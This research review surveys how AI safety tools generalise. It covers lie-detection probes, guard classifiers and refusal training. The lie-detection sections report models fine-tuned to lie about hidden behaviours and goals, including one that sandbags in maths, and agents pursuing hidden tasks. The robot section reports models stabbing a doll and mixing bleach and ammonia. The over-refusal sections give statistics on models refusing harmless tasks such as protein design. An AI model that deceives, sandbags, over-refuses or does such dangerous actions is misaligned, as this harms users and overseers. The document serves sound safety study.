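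Cooney and colleagues studied lies that models learn through fine-tuning. They made 13 models with hidden behaviours that the models deny when asked. One treats every user as a woman. It chooses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentence into French, then says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies that the model's own written reasoning contradicted.

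The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested in a prompt to 0.52 on lies learned in fine-tuning. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat replies.

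This comparison changes both the origin of the lie and its type. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. The standard probe still scored only 0.50, so it fails on this type of lie whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or from the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model but much worse on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning is the likely cause of that probe's lower scores.

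Detectors also do poorly on denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes trained on instruction pairs perform close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on that dataset.

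Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) got a similar result (0.13 to 0.14) in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using a probe trained on fabricated answers on a Mistral model. A probe trained on the denials reached about 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probe trained on fabrications had not learned to use it.

Flattery is another missing subtype. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including empirical facts, logic and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but none worked on replies in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert (AUC about 0.55).

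### Why scores differ between models and datasets

The wording of the replies explains some of the strangest results. In the hazardous-knowledge dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignores the activations and checks only whether the reply denies knowledge would have an AUC of 0.916. A probe that happened to associate denials with honesty would score far below 0.5 for an equally superficial reason.

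They therefore looked only at replies with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play did no better on these replies than random directions in the activations. A detector built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer separated the lies from the honest replies, but clearly on only two of the four models.

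The best layer to probe also varies. Moustafa and colleagues tested their probe at a fifth and at two thirds of the model's depth. Moving to the deeper layer raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a dataset in which the model must convince the user of something false, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions in a harmful context. On the hazardous-knowledge denials, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe at Llama's middle layer ranked the replies well, unlike the benchmark's probe at an earlier layer, but still caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

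Cooney and colleagues ran the standard probe on 31 models, using one set of prompted lies. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Detection was generally easier in more capable models, but one probe may work well on a model where another does not. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, the standard probe scored 0.95 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.68.

Further training of the monitored model can also change the results. Ying and colleagues' probes for other kinds of truth detected flattering lies with an AUC of 0.74 before Llama 70B was trained for chat and 0.62 afterward. A developer who updates the model therefore has reason to test the probe again.

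Some of the low scores may be due to honest replies mislabelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key behind the multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, and the model's judgement differed from the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies. If all of those replies were honest, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of the lies. Errors of this kind would also explain why Moustafa and colleagues got no more than 0.82 on this dataset even when they trained on it, compared with 0.94 or more on the others. Replies from fine-tuned models may also be mislabelled, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have stopped "believing" that it is blue, in which case it isn't lying.

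### What broader training data achieved

If narrow data cause these failures, broader data should help. Ying and colleagues trained one simple probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, including flattery, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. This counts against the suggestion in Natarajan and colleagues' title that no single probe can catch every kind of lie. Their own experiments compared probes that were each trained on a single pair of instructions. But Ying and colleagues' combined probe was trained on examples of every kind in the test, so it did not have to generalise to new ones.

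In a harder test, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on Llama using all the datasets except the one under test. Its average AUC was about 0.92, excluding the hazardous-knowledge denials.

More varied training data has not always helped. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the standard training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, median balanced accuracy across the 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and the mixture never performed best. They used only 1,000 examples, so each type in the mixture probably had about a third as many as it would have had alone, and they did not check whether the differences could be due to chance.

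The largest attempt so far comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026, its paper *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) reported that a detector could produce too many false alarms to be practical when its training data differed from the replies it later screened. In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues released 163,016 labelled transcripts with *Telling FIBS* (2026). The transcripts cover 28 families of situations, including games of deception, pressure to lie and false reports about the use of software tools.

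Probes trained on this collection detected when an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task alongside its official one, with AUCs of up to 0.987. Performance was still improving when the researchers had used all their data. The smaller training sets also drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement reflects more examples, not more variety. The agents had been instructed to pursue the hidden task, so this was another test of requested misbehaviour.

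The researchers also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, just over 0.8 on two and 0.63 on the last, which underperforms in mathematics. Cooney and colleagues' two probes had typically reached 0.75, so this is a large improvement. It cannot be attributed to broader data alone, because the new probe is also a more complex classifier that reads many layers and tokens at once. A much simpler method did equally well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie.

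These results cover a narrower task than the word "deception" in the paper's subtitle implies. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and say they do not aim to detect misleading truths. A customer worried about a model that deceives by omission would need a separate test.

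## Harmful-content classifiers: training-data audits and tests on unseen categories

A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts sent to a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or harmless. Companies run one alongside a chatbot to block harmful content that the chatbot's own training fails to stop. Developers give guard models broad names, such as "safety guard" or "content safety", and a buyer would expect one to recognise any common kind of harm in the languages and formats that customers use. Some developers have published their training data, so outsiders can look for gaps before they run any tests.

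### How developers build a guard model

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how one open guard was built. The researchers started with 13 kinds of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Language models wrote most of the prompts, including harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The researchers then sent prompts to a range of language models, adding an instruction to refuse or to comply, to get both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 labelled these items, and the researchers re-sorted those whose labels did not match the instruction. In a sample of 500, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators in 92% of cases for prompt harm and 82% for response harm. The researchers then fine-tuned an open language model on 86,759 items, made up of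 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response.

Researchers usually score guards by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is a harmful item that the guard caught. A perfect guard scores 1, often written as 100. F1 depends on how common harmful items are in the test. A guard that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 90 if half the items are harmful, but only 64 if a tenth of them are.

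### What can drop out at each step

Developers start with a list of harms, and a harm can be on that list but rare in the training data, or missing from both. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, sorted the WildGuard data by topic and found few examples of child sexual abuse or of suicide and self-harm. For their own dataset, Aegis2.0, they let annotators choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. These descriptions became nine extra categories, including malware and manipulation. This method can find a category the developers forgot, but only if the collected prompts include examples of it.

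A much finer list of categories makes gaps easier to see. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard whose developers planned and counted their training data by 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guards had roughly 9 to 14 categories. They also wrote harmless prompts to match each harmful subcategory, and produced data in 46 languages. The total of 1,259,451 prompts averages about nine per subcategory in each language, so the coverage is broad but thin. The developers state plainly that the guard checks only prompts, not responses.

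Many guard datasets are mostly in English. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) describe the three common ones they used in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* as primarily English. Carelessly adding other languages can introduce a bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard may learn to treat a language itself as suspicious if that language appears in the training data mainly as a disguise for harmful requests.

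The source of the prompts also matters. Only 1,888 of WildGuard's 86,759 training items, about 2%, were prompts from real users. When Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without them, its F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Their own test barely showed the loss, with F1 for prompts going from 88.9 to 88.7, because they had built it from the same kind of machine-written prompts as most of the training data.

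The training data may also lack some formats. A guard trained only on single prompts and single responses has had no examples of long conversations or logs of AI agents using software tools.

### An audit of label combinations

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious kind of gap in two datasets. WildGuardMix is the dataset behind WildGuard, and GR-Train was used to train the guard GuardReasoner to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In both datasets, each response has one label for whether it refuses the request and another for whether it is harmful. The researchers counted the four combinations of these labels among responses to harmful prompts.

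| Labels of the response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A response can refuse a request and still contain harmful material, but WildGuardMix has no examples labeled as both a refusal and harmful, and GR-Train has very few. A program that called every refusal harmless and every compliant answer harmful, regardless of what the response said about the topic, would be right on 89.2% of these WildGuardMix items and 93.2% of the GR-Train items. This rule is a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues described, and training on these data does little to prevent a guard from learning it.

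The problem came from the way the developers generated the responses, so a list of topics would not have exposed it. Rao and colleagues used a matched refusal and a matched compliant answer for each of 10,551 harmful prompts, which account for 21,102 of the 21,286 responses in the audit. They asked the models for one or the other, and no step called for a response that mixed the two. Other developers get a similar split by taking harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without it.

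The zero is partly due to the labelling rules, however. Rao and colleagues count a response that refuses and then complies as compliance, so the 8,341 in the third row may include some mixed responses, and counting labels cannot show how many.

Ghosh and colleagues had the opposite problem when they built Aegis2.0: too few refusals. They collected responses from Mistral 7B, an early open model that answered many harmful requests, so they had another model write 5,200 safe responses. Some are outright refusals, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or change the subject. Harmless responses in Aegis2.0 therefore take more varied forms.

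In tests of the missing combination, three guards trained on the audited datasets missed an additional 16% to 38% of harmful responses, compared with 5% to 6% for two guards trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it.

Feng and colleagues found the gap in the data before testing for the failure it might cause, which is stronger evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the errors. But they describe the results only as consistent with the audit. They did not retrain the same guard with the gap filled, and the guards they compared also differ in size and base model. Two other families, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, showed the same weakness, but their developers have not disclosed what the training data contained.

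The comparison with Aegis2.0 is also harder to interpret than it looks. Under Ghosh and colleagues' rules, a refusal should be labelled safe, so the same combination may be missing from Aegis2.0, and Feng and colleagues did not count how often it occurs there. Another 5,200 safe responses would not fill that gap. If the variety of safe responses is what helped, a reviewer who looked only for empty combinations might have wrongly predicted that guards trained on Aegis2.0 would fail too.

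Feng and colleagues reduced the weakness without new training data. They switched off a small share of the internal components in seven guards, which cut the additional misses by about 79% on average and barely changed the guards' F1 on the ordinary test. This suggests that the guards could already recognise much of the harmful material but gave too much weight to the refusal.

### Leaving whole topics out of training

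A missing topic may matter less than a missing combination of labels. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG, a small guard model, on WildGuardMix, then retrained it without any examples from four randomly chosen topics. They tested both versions on prompts about those topics.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
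| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

On three of the four topics, the guard did about as well without examples as with them. The small differences are probably noise, because the test's roughly 1,700 items are split among 14 topics and many harmless prompts.

The copyright result is probably worse than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to harmful prompts, so the test for each topic seems to have contained no harmless ones. If so, false alarms were impossible, and F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of harmful prompts caught. An F1 of 62.2 would then mean that the guard caught only 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%. It would also mean that the table cannot show whether removing a topic led to more false alarms.

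Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their guard learned general signs of harmful intent instead of memorising words tied to each topic. The first three rows fit that conclusion, but closely related topics stayed in the training data. For example, the researchers removed disinformation campaigns but kept a separate category for harm caused by misinformation.

Copyright has no such related topic, and a request to reproduce a song or a chapter of a novel may contain nothing that sounds dangerous. LEG also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. Even when copyright was in its training data, it did this worse for copyright than for any other topic (F1 of 47.7, against at least 67.6 for the others). A reviewer who finds a topic missing from a dataset could therefore start by checking which remaining topics resemble it.

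### Moving to a new dataset

When researchers remove one topic, the rest of the dataset stays the same, including the style of the prompts and the definition of harm. A customer's data will usually differ in style and definition as well as topic. Islam and Surdeanu also trained a larger version of LEG on each of three datasets and tested it on all three.

| Trained on | F1 on Aegis2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
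|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

On each test, the guards trained on another dataset scored 6 to 20 points lower than the guard trained on the matching data. Some of these lower scores may still be too high, because about a tenth of the Aegis2.0 test prompts are worded almost identically to a prompt in the WildGuardMix training data. This is probably because both datasets reuse prompts from older collections.

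Some of the drop may also come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by relabelling 32,460 items from nine datasets under a single list of 15 harms. Three language models labelled every item, and people decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. The researchers then fine-tuned existing guards on seven of the datasets and kept the other two, ToxicChat and a collection from OpenAI, for testing.

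The four fine-tuned guards tested on the new sources had F1 scores of 90 to 91 on the familiar sources. On the new sources, F1 fell to 66 for Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, 46 for Qwen3Guard 4B and 37 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Accuracy fell much less, from 88–89% to 81–85%.

Harmful items were rarer in the new sources, which lowers F1 by itself, but the published figures show that some guards also got worse. Qwen3Guard 8B misclassified 18.55% of the new items and had an F1 of 0.369. According to the formula, the harmful items it caught therefore made up 5.4% of all new items. The harmful items ShieldGemma caught made up 15.4% of the same set, so at least that share was harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B therefore caught at most 35% of the harmful items (5.4 / 15.4), whereas the same calculation shows that it caught at least 84% in the familiar sources.

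ShieldGemma caught at least 64% of the harmful items in the new sources. It had the same fine-tuning data as Qwen3Guard, and so the same coverage gap at that stage. A reviewer therefore could not have predicted from that data alone how badly either guard would do.

Mo and colleagues also built a system that sends each item to one or more of five specialist guards. It was better at naming the type of harm in the new sources, but its F1 for separating harmful from harmless items was 66, no better than that of the best single guards.

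*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a larger drop for a leading guard, from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The comparison cannot show how much of the drop was due to unfamiliarity, because the new prompts may also have been harder and the public ones may have leaked into the guard's training data.

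### Differences between kinds of harm

To compare guards on many kinds of harm, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 policy documents, from Instagram's rules to the EU AI Act, and extracted over 400 risk categories. Language models then wrote more than 100,000 examples, in matched safe and unsafe versions. The researchers tested 19 guards on these examples. The table gives four guards' F1 scores in some of the domains.

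| Guard | Messaging platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Half of the examples are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 67, and one that tossed a coin would get about 50. Kang and colleagues observe that the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 had a better average than the larger one (48.5 against 42.3). But the smaller version scored between 46 and 52 in every domain, about what a coin toss would achieve. A guard that flags few examples can score far below 50 while giving few false alarms, so a low F1 does not mean that its warnings are worthless.

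Some of these low scores are for harms that a product's label may never have implied it covers. Few buyers would assume that a "content safety" filter enforces the EU AI Act, though a bank might reasonably expect it to flag a request for help with money laundering. WildGuard's list of harms has no finance category but does include fraud, which presumably explains why it did well on finance.

Instagram's rules are a fairer test, since any general guard should handle social media. On those rules, the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech but only 27.3 for people misrepresenting their identity. Kang and colleagues take such differences as a sign that some risks were underrepresented when developers built the guards. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data, and false identities may just be harder to recognise from text.

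Newer versions can change this pattern. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 on Instagram's categories rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and the F1 for misinformation from 4.5 to 69.2. The F1 for hate speech reached 77.7 in the third version, then fell to 73.4 in the fourth. A customer who needs a guard mainly for hate speech would not have benefited from the last upgrade, despite its broader coverage. The benchmark's own coverage is also limited, because most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

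### From prompts to agent logs

A guard can perform better when the format changes. Kang and colleagues compared how guards did on single requests and statements with how they did on full conversations. After excluding five guards that did very badly, they found that 12 of the other 14 did better on conversations about computer code and 13 did better on conversations about cybersecurity. They suggest that the extra context made the harmful intent easier to recognise.

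Agent logs are harder. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on ATBench, a set of long agent logs, and on two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a policy supplied with the input. They also took 1,000 cases from four public guard datasets and presented each in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a single agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the resulting data to make UniGuard.

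| Guard | F1 on ATBench (agent logs) | F1 on PolicyGuardBench | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, trained on policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG 4B, trained on agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Neither a larger model nor training on policy violations helped with agent logs. UniGuard's F1 averaged 45.1 points higher than that of the model it started from. Its training data included agent logs, so ATBench tested it on a new style of log in a familiar format. The other two benchmarks are better evidence of generalisation because they supplied policies absent from its training.

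The broader data account for only part of the improvement. Pham and colleagues also trained the model to represent the same case similarly in every format, and to be less confident when its verdicts on different versions disagreed. Without these two additions, average F1 was 55.7, compared with 23.6 before fine-tuning and 68.7 with the full method. Ordinary training on the new data therefore kept about 70% of the gain, though some of that may come from the new output layer that all the fine-tuned versions had. When the researchers removed one format at a time from the training data, they found that the agent logs were especially important.

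UniGuard's average F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. Fine-tuning may have reduced performance more in Mo and colleagues' experiment. Before any extra training, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on OpenAI's collection, while the larger versions that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on other sources scored only 46 and 37 on the two datasets combined. The labels differ between the studies, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a guard may lose coverage of some cases when a developer fine-tunes it on data that leave them out.

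All of UniGuard's cases came from existing datasets, so rewriting them in more formats could not add kinds of harm that those datasets left out. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard will recognise entirely new kinds of harm.

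## Refusal training tested outside its training conditions

Refusal training changes a chatbot so that it declines harmful requests, whereas a guard model checks the chatbot's messages from outside. The claim that a model "refuses harmful requests" has no stated limits, so a reasonable reader would expect the model to decline in every language it supports, however the user words the request, on the twentieth message as well as the first, and whether it answers in text or moves a robot arm. The reader would also expect it to keep answering harmless requests, although a program that declined everything would satisfy the literal claim.

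Models decline unsafe requests, but they also decline questions they cannot answer, such as those about a person who does not exist. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal rely on overlapping but different internal signals. Probes trained to detect unsafe requests were 80% to 86% accurate on unanswerable questions, but probes trained on unanswerable questions were only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe requests, where guessing gives 50%.

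### How developers make refusal data

For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a refusal dataset in 12 European languages. They combined 14 categories of crime with 10 writing styles, such as slang, and had language models write requests for each combination. They kept only the requests that two guard models both labelled unsafe. A language model instructed to refuse then wrote the preferred reply to each request, and a version of the same model without its safety training wrote the rejected, harmful one. After more filtering, over 4,000 pairs of replies remained per language. The researchers audited 1,200 of the refusals by hand and found all of them valid.

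They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

Each step limits what the data cover. The list of categories determines which harms can appear, and a harmful request drops out if either guard model fails to recognise it. Each example is a single request with a single written reply, so there are no long conversations or tool use. The preferred reply is always a refusal, so the data contain no harmless requests for the model to answer. The data cover twelve languages, which is unusually broad. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

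### From one language to others

In 2024, two groups found that preference training in English also changed how models behaved in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They had the trained models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, a smaller proportional drop, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of that model's parameters.

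They traced the effect to internal components that respond to toxic text in many languages. The English training had made these components less active. The training also worked better in languages whose sentences the model represented much like their English translations. This is the mechanism suggested earlier for why the sentiment classifier trained on English reviews worked in French.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, measured the general quality of answers. They trained a model on 50,000 English prompts, then tested it in languages absent from the training data. GPT-4 Turbo judged its answers better than the original model's 46.3% of the time, with ties allowed. When they spread the same number of prompts over five languages, the figure rose to 54.9%, so the gain came from the variety of languages and not from more data.

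Neither group measured refusal, but Li and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found that refusal of malicious requests transfers poorly between languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this transfer directly. They started from two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose safety training others had undone, then trained them on different parts of the new dataset. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. The widely used languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

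| Refusal data (number of examples) | 8B model, widely used languages | 8B model, other languages | 70B model, widely used languages | 70B model, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only (2,889) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six widely used languages (17,334) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve (34,668) | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
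| Meta's released model, for comparison | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Training on English data alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the smaller model, it worked better in the six less common languages than training on all twelve languages did, with a twelfth as many examples. The abstract's conclusion that English-only training is "insufficient" therefore depends on the larger model's results. After English-only training, that model still answered 19.8% of the harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. The amount of data may explain some of this difference. But after training on the six widely used languages, with six times as many examples as English alone, the model still answered 11.1% of the harmful requests in Slovenian.

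The smaller model had good results, but English-only training reduced the share of its replies in the user's language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, but the user may not understand it.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on each language separately. When trained on English data, it answered at most 6.2% of the harmful requests in any language, but when trained on Latvian data, it still answered 35.0% of those in English. In seven of the other eleven languages, English data worked better than data in the language itself. One possible reason is that the model had once learned to refuse, perhaps mainly in English, and the new examples partly restored that behaviour. If so, a model with no earlier safety training might generalise less well.

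How often a model gives harmful answers also depends on the base model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports on two models that had refusal training only in widely used languages. On one multilingual test, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the prompts and Qwen3 8B to 5.9%. On a second test, Qwen3 8B did so for 23.4%. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied a Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and concluded that languages share a refusal mechanism to varying degrees.

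### From chat to robot control

A change of setting can have a much larger effect than a change of language. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (October 2026), Sun, Leet and colleagues gave seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same five tasks, both in text and as controllers of a two-armed robot. The tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The researchers first tested robot control in simulation, and the last four rows of the table give those results.

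| What the model does | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Gives a user step-by-step instructions in text | 73% |
| Gives its plan in text, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes code that moves the robot, without seeing images | 25% |
| Sees camera images and directs the grippers | 19% |
| Does the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and sets the angles of the joints | 19% |

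When given the list of objects, the models refused the burner, toaster and power-bank tasks in 172 of 210 text samples, but they never refused when they directed the grippers. Being unaware of what was on the table therefore doesn't fully explain why they didn't refuse.

Six of the models then controlled a real robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials when directing the grippers, close to the 19% in simulation. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but none of its trials on the real robot.

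Both Claude models refused to stab the doll more often on the real robot than in text. In all ten text samples, both gave a user instructions for stabbing it. On the robot, the four models outside OpenAI's Sol series refused 70 of 78 doll trials, so each Claude model must have refused most of its own. The transcripts suggest that doubt about the object may explain the difference. About half of the doll refusals that came before the robot moved cited the possibility that the doll was a real infant, which the text version ruled out by naming the object.

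The transcripts show several different failures behind the overall drop, which Sun and colleagues call a failure of safety training to generalise from text to action. Some models misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. Others identified the object but missed the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those. In the 174 burner runs where a model complied, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these hazards in text. The clearest failure to refuse was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which identified the doll and stabbed it in three trials, although it refused to do so in every text sample.

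A coverage gap is a plausible cause of both the missed dangers and the failure with the doll, because a model may learn to look for harm in the wording of a question without learning to look for it while planning a movement. But Sun and colleagues did not examine the models' training data, so they could not confirm that it lacked such tasks. They tested only one wording per task, with five simulated trials per model and interface, and a language model labelled the simulated results. The exact percentages could easily change with other tasks, but a drop from 73% to about 19%, repeated on a real robot, is too large for those limits to explain.

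### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal has also failed to carry over to some rewordings of harmful requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, fixed this by adding such examples to the training data, but this also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

Over-refusal can arise when a model learns surface features of harmful requests instead of the harm. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which models refuse safe prompts that contain unsafe-looking cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests this cause directly with five versions of a training set of 256 harmful requests. In each version, only the replies to requests with one keyword contained a statement of refusal. The resulting models complied less often with harmless requests that contained that keyword, while their responses to other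 requests barely changed.

Entire phrases can have the same effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also come to associate refusal with creating videos, or even with asking for help. Developers try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers, and training then minimises

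total loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones),

where a lower α gives the harmless examples more weight.

Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of each training request and gave what remained to a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse the originals. The model refused all of these harmless requests when α was 1 and 71% of them when α was 0.2. Before this training, it had refused under 4%. Rewording the requests to make them less like the originals lowered the refusal rate at α = 0.2 from 71% to 45%.

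They then compared two sets of harmless examples. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers. The other had only 248 examples, which they made by removing the harm from the harmful training requests.

| Training of the Llama model | Maths problems refused | Database tasks refused | Harmless but harmful-looking requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
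| None | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and general harmless examples | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and matched harmless examples | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

So the harmless half of the training data can have a coverage gap too, and 248 well-chosen examples narrowed it more than 22,000 general ones did. Even with the well-chosen examples, the model refused 59% of harmless requests that looked harmful, and it answered a few more harmful ones. The effect varies between models, as a Qwen model refused only 30% of the maths problems after training with the general examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify replies.

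Older tests no longer reveal much over-refusal, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models got nearly perfect scores on the classic tests. But in *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a lot of over-refusal in biology. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, differing mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. In May 2026 they gave each version to 19 models five times. The models refused about 20% of the tasks on human proteins, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 91.5%.

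| Model | Human proteins refused | Most tightly controlled targets refused | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
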